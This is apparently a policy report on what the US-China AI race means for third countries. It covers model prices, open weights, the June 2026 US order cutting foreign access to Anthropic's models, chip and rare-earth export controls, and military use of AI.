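The part about hostile use draws most on the work of Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations at Harvard. His teacher Kenneth Waltz had argued that states band together against whichever state is most powerful. Walt recalled in *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism* (Fletcher Security Review, 2024) that he noticed the Cold War didn't fit this theory. Britain, France, Germany and Japan sided with the United States even though it was much stronger than the Soviet Union.

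Walt concluded that states respond to threats, and that how threatening a state is depends on its power, how close it is, whether its forces suit conquest, and whether it seems to want to change borders or governments. The Soviet Union was weaker than the United States but more threatening to its neighbours on the other three. More recently, Sweden and Finland joined NATO because Russia had become more dangerous, although it was no stronger than the Soviet Union had been.

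An AI lead is a kind of power, so on Walt's account it needn't alarm a country the leader doesn't want to harm. Distance probably offers less protection than it used to, since a cyberattack can come from anywhere. Intentions therefore matter even more, and they can change. Walt (2026), in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, lists President Trump's stated ambitions towards Canada, Greenland and Panama, and notes that Canada's prime minister went to Beijing in January and described a new strategic partnership.

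Walt (2026), in *The Predatory Hegemon*, adds that Trump put a 40% tariff on Brazil in a failed attempt to win a pardon for its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. Danish military intelligence warned in December 2025 that the United States no longer ruled out using force even against allies. None of this involved AI, but a few years ago Denmark and Canada would have put p(US) close to zero, and they can't now. A country needs to estimate the risk for as long as the lead lasts, because a lasting lead could pass to governments in Washington or Beijing that are very different from the present ones.

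Under Walt's theory, other countries also have reason to fear a very large lead by any state, because power is still part of what makes a state threatening. He argues that having several great powers lets other states reduce their dependence on any one of them. For example, after Trump raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50%, India's prime minister flew to China for a summit with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. A country can reduce its dependence this way only if the second power has something useful to offer.

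### The nuclear comparison

The atomic bomb is the usual example of a weapon that was worth having first. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, by Sam Roggeveen, agrees that being first mattered in 1945, since the Second World War would have gone differently if Nazi Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb before the United States. Roggeveen is less sure that coming second, third or fourth made as much difference during the Cold War. One explanation is deterrence, because once a country could strike back with nuclear weapons, the damage from retaliation would outweigh any gain from attacking it. Walt finds this persuasive but notes that the nuclear powers have kept looking for an advantage.

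The United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb, and the writer Dan Wang, whom Roggeveen quotes, expects the same with AI. If American labs build superintelligence, he thinks Chinese labs are close enough to follow soon after.

The nuclear comparison is less comforting for third countries, because most of them never had a bomb to strike back with and had to care which nuclear power threatened them and which would protect them. The comparison also assumes that the second country catches up before the first uses its lead. If AI gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage within weeks, a better comparison would be 1945, when only the United States had the bomb, and who leads could matter enormously.

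### What would count against the claim

The formula omits several things that might distinguish the two leaders. Models may reflect the political values of the country that trained them. Technical standards set by the leader could make it expensive to switch suppliers later. The leader might also use AI to keep friendly governments in power abroad. A surveillance system can benefit a ruler while harming everyone else.

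The two powers may also differ in how likely they are to lose control of their AI, and this difference could easily outweigh the others. If the poor country would lose 2,000 points when either power lost control, a difference of one percentage point in the risk changes its expected outcome by 20 points, which is two-thirds of everything it gains from AI in the example.

A defender of the claim could add a term for each of these, but that would make the claim true by definition. It is better to leave the claim as it stands and look for evidence against it. If a country wants America to lead because it fears a Chinese attack, that doesn't count against the claim, since the formula already includes that fear. A preference in an opinion poll isn't enough either, because people can be wrong about what is good for them.

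Countries that can get similar access to AI from both powers, and have little to fear from either, would be the best test of the claim that it makes no difference who leads. It would count against the claim if such countries became more repressive after adopting one power's models but not the other's, or if an early choice of standards left some of them much poorer decades later. It would also count against the claim if one power's developers kept having more serious accidents with systems they could not control.

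The claim could pass all of these tests and still be of little use. If most countries would get much better access under one power, or have much more to fear from the other, then who leads matters to most countries.

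## Which power offers cheaper access to AI, and how much is access worth?

By late 2026, a third country had little reason to prefer American or Chinese AI on price alone. China earned its reputation for cheap AI, but American companies have since cut their prices a lot, and Chinese companies have raised some of theirs. American and Chinese suppliers now differ more in whether a customer can download the model, where it runs and who sees the data than in price.

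### What each power charges

Developers charge for hosted models by the token, a piece of text that averages three or four characters in English, according to Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing*. Output tokens, which the model generates, cost more than input tokens, which the customer sends. The best American models on general sale, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. OpenAI's mid-priced model, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs $2 per million for input and $10 for output. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the flagship of the Beijing company Moonshot AI, costs the same as Sol, according to *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), a comparison by the billing-software firm Solvimon.

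Among small models, the American one is now slightly cheaper than the Chinese one. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash costs $0.15 and $0.60, and twice that at busy times, according to *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Doets, 2026).

The gap was much wider a few months earlier. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed V4 Flash at $0.14 and $0.28 in June. GPT-5.6 Luna, the nearest American equivalent, cost $1 and $6 until OpenAI cut its price by 80% on 30 July, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's forum. The two models were about equally good. An updated V4 Flash scored one point below Luna on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of many benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*.

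Some comparisons from that period exaggerate China's price advantage. The Straits Times' *China's Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout* reported that a standard task cost two cents on V4 Flash and $2.75 on Claude Fable 5. This compares a small Chinese model with the strongest American one, and most of the price difference comes from model size.

List prices can also change at short notice. The price of Google's Gemini 4 Argon doubled to $4 and $20 on 1 December, when a promotion ended, according to Google Cloud.

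### Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, a month after the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, as The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) noted. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reports that Artificial Analysis gave K3 57 points, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. One weakness that would matter in a clinic was K3's hallucination rate (how often it makes up an answer when it doesn't know one), which was 51%, up from 39% for its predecessor.

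Alarmed investors sold shares in Moonshot's Chinese rival Z.AI, which fell 28%, and chip stocks also fell. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* described K3 as combining near-frontier performance, open weights and much lower prices.

The evidence for the lower prices is weak. K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, more than three times as much as the model it replaced. That was about half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol at the time, but K3 used many more tokens per task, so a task cost about the same on both models (about $0.94 on K3). K3 still cost about half as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which scored one point lower.

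American companies didn't match Moonshot's open weights. Moonshot released them on 27 July as a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who reviews new models. Just holding the model in memory would take about 20 Nvidia H100 chips, at 80 gigabytes each. A university or ministry could more easily run the earlier Kimi K2.5, which is 595 gigabytes and which Willison expected to fit on two $10,000 desktop computers.

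K3's licence is stricter than its predecessors'. If a company sells access to AI models and its group takes in more than $20 million over any 12 months, it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A health ministry running K3 for its own clinics wouldn't need one, but a national telecoms company that wanted to sell local firms access to K3 probably would. DeepSeek publishes V4.1 Flash under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

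Open weights don't guarantee a low price either, because hosts still have to pay for chips and electricity. Seven companies offered K3 on the OpenRouter marketplace on the day of the download, mostly at Moonshot's own price. Competition lowered prices more for a smaller model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which the independent host Doubleword sells for $0.09 and $0.18, less than DeepSeek ever charged.

K3 may have helped customers who never used it. In the weeks after its launch, OpenAI made its July price cuts and Anthropic cancelled a planned price rise for its Sonnet 5 model. The timing fits the idea that other countries get better terms when the US and China are close in the AI race, but it doesn't prove that K3 was the cause, since American companies also compete with one another.

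Moonshot could stop publishing its models' weights. It launched K3.1 Pro in October and promised the weights by 4 November, but Solvimon still listed them as "announced" on 25 November. Moonshot is retiring its K2 models from its own service by the end of December, though anyone who downloaded the weights can keep running them.

### Hosting, data and languages

OpenAI charges 10% extra to process data in a chosen region, and Google charges about the same extra for Gemini 4 Argon. That is a small price for a government whose laws require data to stay nearby, if the company has a data centre in the right place. Anthropic keeps text sent to its Fable models for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring. It also passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity to weaker models unless the customer qualifies for an exemption, so a foreign laboratory that pays for the best model may get answers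 from a weaker one.

Users of DeepSeek's own service send their data to a Chinese company. If they download the model instead, they can keep the data on their own machines, although Chinese models censor some political subjects even then.

American and French companies also offer open alternatives. Google's Gemma 4 31B costs about $0.12 and $0.37 from outside hosts, according to LM Market Cap's *Google AI pricing*. France's Mistral Large 4, whose weights are also public, costs $0.70 and $2.10. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

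Chinese companies have made more of an effort to advertise their models' support for other languages. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, noted that Alibaba's Qwen3 models reportedly supported 119 languages and dialects, including Bengali, Burmese and Urdu, while Meta's Llama 4 supported 12. Carnegie was unsure how much of this was marketing. The comparison also leaves out closed American models, which work in far more than 12 languages.

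### The bill for a public service

Suppose a tutoring assistant serves a million pupils, each pupil has 150 sessions a year, and each session uses 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. Each pupil then uses 1.5 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens a year. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, that costs 1.5 × $2 + 0.3 × $10 = $6 per pupil.

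| Model | Developer's country | Open weights | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per pupil per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | US | No | $8 / $40 | $24.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | US | No | $2 / $10 | $6.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Promised | $2 / $10 | $6.00 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | Yes | $0.70 / $2.10 | $1.68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | China | Yes | $0.15 / $0.60 | $0.41 |
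| GPT-6 Luna | US | No | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | US | Yes | $0.12 / $0.37 | $0.29 |

For the whole country, the best American models would cost $24 million a year, while the small American and Chinese models would cost less than half a million. Choosing a smaller model saves far more than switching between American and Chinese models.

DeepSeek's price list doubles its rates on weekdays from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC. The second period is 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. in Nairobi, so a Kenyan school could pay up to $0.81 per pupil, while a school in São Paulo would pay the off-peak rate throughout the school day.

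These figures are rough because they assume that every model uses the same number of tokens, though K3 did not. They also ignore discounts for repeated text, which would reduce the cost of a tutor that starts every lesson with the same instructions. Text in languages such as Burmese or Amharic often takes several times as many tokens as the same text in English, so tutoring might cost the most for the poorest pupils.

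### How quickly prices fall

In September 2026, Roodman and Bye estimated for Epoch AI how fast the cost of a given level of AI ability is falling (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). They worked out the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In their main example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam fell from 30 cents a question with one OpenAI model in January 2025 to 0.04 cents with another less than 18 months later.

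At that rate, prices fall by three-quarters in about six and a half months, which equals the gap between the $24 tutor and the $6 one. A country that can wait that long therefore has less reason to worry about which power's AI is cheaper today.

Rates vary widely around this average. Costs fell 75-fold a year when a score had just been reached for the first time but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies charge a premium until rivals catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year for two mathematics tests. Roodman and Bye also warned that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. A tutoring service, for example, has to pay staff to check and fix the AI, and those costs won't fall 13-fold.

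### Who uses which country's AI

Microsoft publishes the best-known estimates of AI use by country. It measures how many people use AI tools on devices that send it data, then adjusts for its market share and for how many people are online. In January 2026 it estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the richer countries of the "Global North" had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the "Global South". The United Arab Emirates ranked first with 64%, while the United States ranked 24th with 28.3%. That supports Bhidé's point that inventing a technology and using it widely are different things. The figures are probably least reliable for poor countries, where many people go online only by phone and Microsoft has less data on them.

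Microsoft also estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in 140 markets in the weeks after its release in early 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but many people who download an app soon stop using it. App figures also leave out companies that run Chinese models on their own machines. In September 2026, for instance, the Saudi start-up Humain unveiled a platform built on a Chinese open model, Business Standard reported.

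The Chinese state also pays for AI abroad. AidData, a research lab at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, has found Chinese official grants and loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to Business Standard. Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana and Bangladesh are among the largest recipients. AidData's earlier *China's AI Exports Database (CAIED)* (2023) covered 155 projects in 65 countries between 2000 and 2017. Solomon (2023), in *AidData and RAND release new dataset, report on China's AI exports*, valued the projects at nearly $4.5 billion.

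That is about $250 million a year, spread over dozens of countries. Those earlier projects all predate modern chatbots, and "enabling" AI can mean building the infrastructure for it. So the count shows that China has long-standing relationships with these governments, but it is much weaker evidence of how many of their citizens use Chinese AI.

### The American AI Exports Program

The American approach is to sell AI in complete packages. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications for particular countries or regions. The government supports the proposals it selects with diplomacy and help getting loans and guarantees.

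The order relied on existing public lenders, which had done little for AI. The Export-Import Bank has a programme to help American exporters compete with China in ten sectors. The Carnegie Endowment found that 88% of the programme's support between 2020 and 2023 went to renewable energy and wireless communications, and the other eight sectors, including AI, shared the rest. At least 51% of a project's value normally had to come from American goods or services, which is hard when the supply chain crosses several countries.

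Chinese suppliers had a head start with governments that needed finance. Carnegie reported that their cloud services in Southeast Asia typically cost 20–40% less than American ones, and that Chinese state banks were more willing to lend to risky borrowers. The United States had the advantage of being the only country that could export advanced chips in large numbers. An AI package built around a data centre suits countries that can afford one, and the US government had concentrated on wealthy customers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A country that wants cheap AI tutoring may gain more from a price cut by OpenAI than from either government's programme.

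### What access is worth

The value of access is what a country gains from AI after paying for the model and everything needed to use it. Suppose the tutor is worth $40 a year to each pupil, and each pupil needs a $100 tablet that lasts four years, which works out to $25 a year. The country then gains $14.59 a year per pupil with DeepSeek's model and $14.70 with GPT-6 Luna. It loses $9 with either of the best American models, unless they teach much better than the cheaper ones. If the schools have no electricity, it gains nothing from any of them.

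Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the innovations and prices fell, so most of the value went to customers. If AI follows the same pattern, countries that only buy it could still gain a great deal. But Nordhaus studied the American economy as a whole, and his figure doesn't measure how much of the value reached foreigners.

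According to a newer argument, the gains from AI could reach other countries because AI creates value only in combination with other things, such as factories, physical labour, local expertise and trusted brands. When several AI companies sell similar models, competition lowers their prices, and more of the gain goes to the owners of whatever remains scarce. Since most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, much of the gain should arise there too. On this view, a German machine maker with access to good AI could do well even though Germany has no frontier developer.

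Like Krugman's model, the argument depends on competition among the companies, but it also depends on those other inputs staying scarce. Competition is strong among small models. Very few companies supply the best models, and Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same price for theirs. That could mean that they compete closely or that neither wants to start a price war. The price of the best models would probably rise if one company pulled far ahead.

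The second condition could fail if AI replaces the workers who are supposed to share in the gains. Local expertise is worth less once a model can supply it too. If a country relies on call centres for income, cheap AI could lower the price of what it sells by more than the country saves on what it buys. Krugman's reassurance about falling prices applies less well to such a country, because the Europeans he describes kept jobs in industries where they were as productive as Americans.

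*The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper (Cerutti et al., 2025), estimates that AI could boost growth in advanced economies more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Its model accounts for how much of a country's work AI can help with, how ready the country is to use AI, and what access it has to data and technology. Better access and preparation narrowed the gap but were unlikely to close it. One reason for the gap is that poor countries have fewer office jobs. An earlier IMF study estimated that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income ones.

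Many poor countries also lack the infrastructure. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that Africa and Latin America had almost no AI computing hubs, and that no large American cloud company had a full-scale data centre in Nigeria, which had over 19,000 technology start-ups. A pupil can use a model that runs on another continent, so tutoring depends less on local chips than on electricity, internet connections and trained teachers. Local chips matter more to a government that wants to keep its data in the country or run a model that nobody else can switch off.

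Other countries have the most reason to care about access to the leader's own models for work that cheap models can't do well enough. The gap in usefulness between the best models and cheap or open alternatives is sometimes called the frontier premium. It may be close to zero for explaining fractions, but it can be large for harder work. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete real freelance projects to a client's standard, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 21.3% for its cheaper Opus 5.5. A software company that can only get the weaker kind of model will struggle against rivals with the stronger kind, even if its own model is free.

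## Can the leader take access away?

A government with legal authority over an AI company can cut off the company's foreign customers, as the United States did in June 2026. Because the company runs its closed models on machines it controls, a government order to the company takes effect in every country at once, regardless of customers' contracts or local law. Customers who pay extra to have their data processed nearby are not protected, because the order binds the company wherever its machines are.

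### Denial and surveillance

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named the general mechanism "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 article. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users join the hub that others already use. A state with legal power over a hub can cut its rivals off from the network or monitor what passes through it. Their best-known example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for cross-border payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European law and American pressure.

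A handful of American companies are now hubs of this kind for the best AI models. The June case involved denial of access, but surveillance is possible too. Anthropic already stores text sent to its Fable models for 30 days, and it promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to tell the US government quickly about significant patterns of misuse. This doesn't show that American officials read foreign customers' prompts, but a company that must obey American courts keeps a foreign ministry's questions for a month. A ministry that uses DeepSeek's own service has a similar problem with Beijing.

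### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, so that they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. On 2 June it added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, names 14 of the countries. Eight are in Europe, none are in Africa or Latin America, and the other six are Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and India.

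On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. By several accounts, including Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026), this was the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than at hardware.

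The order was a confidential letter telling one company that it now needed a licence. The Commerce Department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. The ban therefore covered a British hospital as well as a Chinese army unit. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

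The government cited national security, because officials worried that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details, that the weakness it had been shown was minor, and that other public models could do the same things. It said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models under a law with clear and fair procedures. Anthropic was losing customers, so it had a commercial reason to play down the danger.

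Washington then limited OpenAI in a different way. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 before its launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI released it the next day to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and "global partners".

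The restrictions ended in stages:

- On 26 June Commerce allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5. The permission extended to their foreign employees and Anthropic's, as Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explained.
- On 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, and customers got the model back the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported weakness, and some harmless requests with it. It also promised the government earlier access to its future models for testing.
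- On 9 July OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone, after more government testing.

A White House official insisted that OpenAI had never needed permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and cited an executive order of 2 June that rules out compulsory licensing of AI models. The official may be right about the law, but OpenAI had good reason to agree to the request, which came less than two weeks after Commerce had shut down the best models of OpenAI's main rival.

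### First reactions abroad

Allied governments mostly complained about being treated as a threat. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's digital chief, said Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*, 2026). A Commission spokesman said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, 2026). Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said the ban showed the danger of relying too much on certain models (The Edge Singapore). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the central question for British defence was now "our AI capability" (interview with Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026).

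At the G7 meeting in Evian that week, President Macron of France had lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He warned them that a United States able to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt its own AI companies as well as their customers, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that the leaders discussed giving foreign "trusted partners" access. Macron's immediate aim, then, was to get the United States to restore access.

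### How much did foreigners lose?

Customers probably didn't lose much this time. The shutdown lasted 18 days, Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and they could fall back on Anthropic's older models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Chinese open-weight models. An order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do far more damage.

Washington also made no public demand of any foreign government, and American customers lost access too. So the episode is strong evidence that the United States can cut off the world's access within hours, but weaker evidence that it wants to do so to coerce other countries.

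But the June settlement covered only those two models, and the government could still act in the same way against any future one, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Restricted access is now normal for the strongest models. When Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale in September, it limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

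A court might still limit the government's power. Export law covers the "release" of technology to foreigners, but a customer who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Harvard Law Review therefore finds the order's legal basis novel and uncertain, and a company sued over it on 23 June. The government will probably argue that access amounts to a transfer because a customer can use a model's replies to train a copy. Even a government loss would reassure other countries only a little, because Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening, lawsuits take months, and Congress could write a clearer law.

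### Chips as a lever

The United States had earlier tried to ration AI hardware by country. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published its diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers:

- Eighteen close allies and partners could buy as many advanced chips as they liked.
- About 120 countries could each import roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice that if they reached an agreement with Washington.
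- About 20 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, could buy essentially none.

Being an ally did not guarantee a place in the first tier. The list in Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) puts 19 of NATO's 32 members in the second tier, including Poland, Portugal and Turkey. The rule also split the European Union, with ten members in the first tier and 17 in the second. Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025) noted with some surprise in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* that Israel and Switzerland were in the second tier too.

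The cap would not have hurt most of these countries in the short term. Poland had about 5,000 advanced chips, a tenth of its allowance, but Wójtowicz and Zaręba expected that 50,000 would eventually be too few for Polish companies to build leading models. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* nevertheless predicted that Poland and the Baltic states would bitterly resent the rule.

The rule was partly meant to win concessions. Companies from the second tier could buy far more than the cap if they met American security standards and promised not to use the chips to violate human rights. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) traces the idea to a deal with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. After months of talks, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner, and in return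 it got Nvidia chips. Washington won these concessions by withholding a licence, without taking away anything G42 already had.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. National Law Review warned in July 2026 that Commerce could revive it without notice. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed most of it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

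Under that new rule, sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence, because Washington fears that buyers there will pass them on to China. Even Thailand, a US treaty ally, is covered. Sales to American companies' data centres in the five countries are exempt, so a Brazilian firm may find it easier to rent chips from an American company in São Paulo than to buy its own. Renting would leave the firm more exposed to an order like the one in June.

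The rule also applies after the sale. A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence before it rents a large amount of computing to Chinese companies, even if it bought its chips lawfully. The threshold is the computing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which is small for a commercial AI data centre. Operators already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule said it was closing a way around existing limits and still wanted the world to adopt American technology (BIS, 2026).

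### What Beijing can withhold

Anybody can download most of China's strongest models, and no government can recall a file from thousands of foreign computers. A university that downloaded Kimi K3 in July can run it for as long as it has suitable machines, even if Moonshot goes bankrupt or Beijing forbids the company to deal with foreigners.

Beijing could still stop Chinese labs from releasing their next models. If it did and nobody replaced them, a country using today's open models would fall from about four months behind the frontier to about 16 months behind within a year. It could still use those models for tutoring or translation, but its software companies would struggle against foreign competitors with newer ones. American and French open-weight models would make up for part of the loss.

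Chinese labs were still publishing strong models in the summer of 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June under a licence that allows almost any use, and Moonshot followed with K3 in July. Moonshot's delay in publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro that autumn may have been purely commercial. But Beijing could restrict future releases by adding model weights to its list of technologies that need an export licence. In 2020 it added algorithms that recommend content to users, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok's American business.

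Such a change would quickly affect some national AI projects, because they build on Chinese models. National Law Review cites K2 Think in the United Arab Emirates and SEA-LION in Singapore, both based on Alibaba's Qwen.

China has little power to deny other countries AI chips, because it hardly exports any. Its strongest leverage is in rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began to require export licences for seven of them. The requirement also applied to buyers in countries that had no part in the dispute, and within weeks carmakers in Europe and Japan had stopped some production lines. British hospitals were similarly affected when they lost Fable 5 over an American security worry. In October China announced wider rules, including case-by-case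 review of rare earth exports for making advanced chips, but then suspended them as part of a truce with Washington.

### Comparing the two kinds of dependence

What a foreign government can take away depends more on how a country gets its AI than on which power supplies it.

| What the country uses | What the supplier's government can stop | What the country keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model | All use, within hours | Nothing of the model |
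| A downloaded model | Future versions | The current version |
| Chips it owns | Replacements and some new uses | The chips, until they wear out |
| Chips it rents from a foreign company | All use | Nothing |

Once downloaded, Google's open Gemma models are as hard to take back as DeepSeek's, and Beijing could shut down DeepSeek's hosted service as quickly as Washington shut down Fable 5. In practice, depending on American AI differs from depending on Chinese AI because the best models are American and hosted, while the best downloadable ones are Chinese. That could change if China took the lead and its companies stopped releasing their best models for download.

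The US also has power over people who use Chinese models. Most of them run those models on American-designed chips. National Law Review warns that a business subject to US export rules can break them by how it works with a Chinese model. China's only comparable hold over customers of American AI is its control of materials that go into the hardware.

The risk of a cut-off is not usually a good reason to refuse the better model. Suppose a hosted frontier model is worth 20 points a year more to a country than the best model it can download, and each year there is a 10% chance of a cut-off, which wipes out that year's gain and does a further K points of harm through disruption. The hosted model's expected advantage is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × K, which is positive if K is below 180. With these invented numbers, a country should refuse the hosted model only if the disruption would do more than nine times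 as much harm as a year's gain does good. Harm on that scale is very unlikely for a tutoring service that can switch to another model over a weekend, but more plausible for a system that defends an electricity grid against cyberattacks.

Keeping a downloaded model ready as a backup makes K smaller. It also helps in negotiations, a benefit the calculation leaves out. G42 gave up its Chinese partners because it had no other source of good chips, and a government that could not run its hospitals without one company's model would be in a similarly weak position.

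## Could the leader's AI be used against other countries?

The United States has already used AI to choose bombing targets abroad, and people working for the Chinese state appear to have used it to spy on other countries. Most of the public evidence about China comes from American companies and officials, who have their own interests. In several of the Chinese cases the AI was American, so China didn't need to lead in AI to do harm.

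### Military force

The clearest case is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces chose targets with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that puts satellite images, drone video, radar signals and intercepted communications on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets, and an officer can select one, compare the weapons available and order the strike. The system has also included Anthropic's Claude since late 2024. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that commanders can ask for lists of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance, and get new lists within minutes of an attack.

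AI mainly added speed. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In earlier army exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000. An anonymous official credited language models like Claude with a further fivefold gain in speed, but one anonymous claim is weak evidence for such a large gain. A country with few aircraft and missiles would gain little from Maven, because it couldn't strike most of the targets on a list of 1,000.

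It is harder to say whether AI caused more civilian deaths. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. A preliminary US military assessment found that intelligence maps still showed the school as part of a military base, and that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Both explanations could be partly right, since people who review more targets in less time are less likely to notice an outdated map.

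The US military also reportedly used Claude in its January 2026 attack on Venezuela, in which US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro, according to the Brennan Center. It is unclear what Claude contributed.

China has not used AI in a comparable war, but Chinese companies may have helped Iran in this one. MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou, uses AI to label aircraft, ships and missile defences in satellite images. It published pictures of American forces gathering at bases in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and elsewhere. US defence intelligence believed that Iran used these images to refine its targeting, according to Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* (2026), which cites ABC News.

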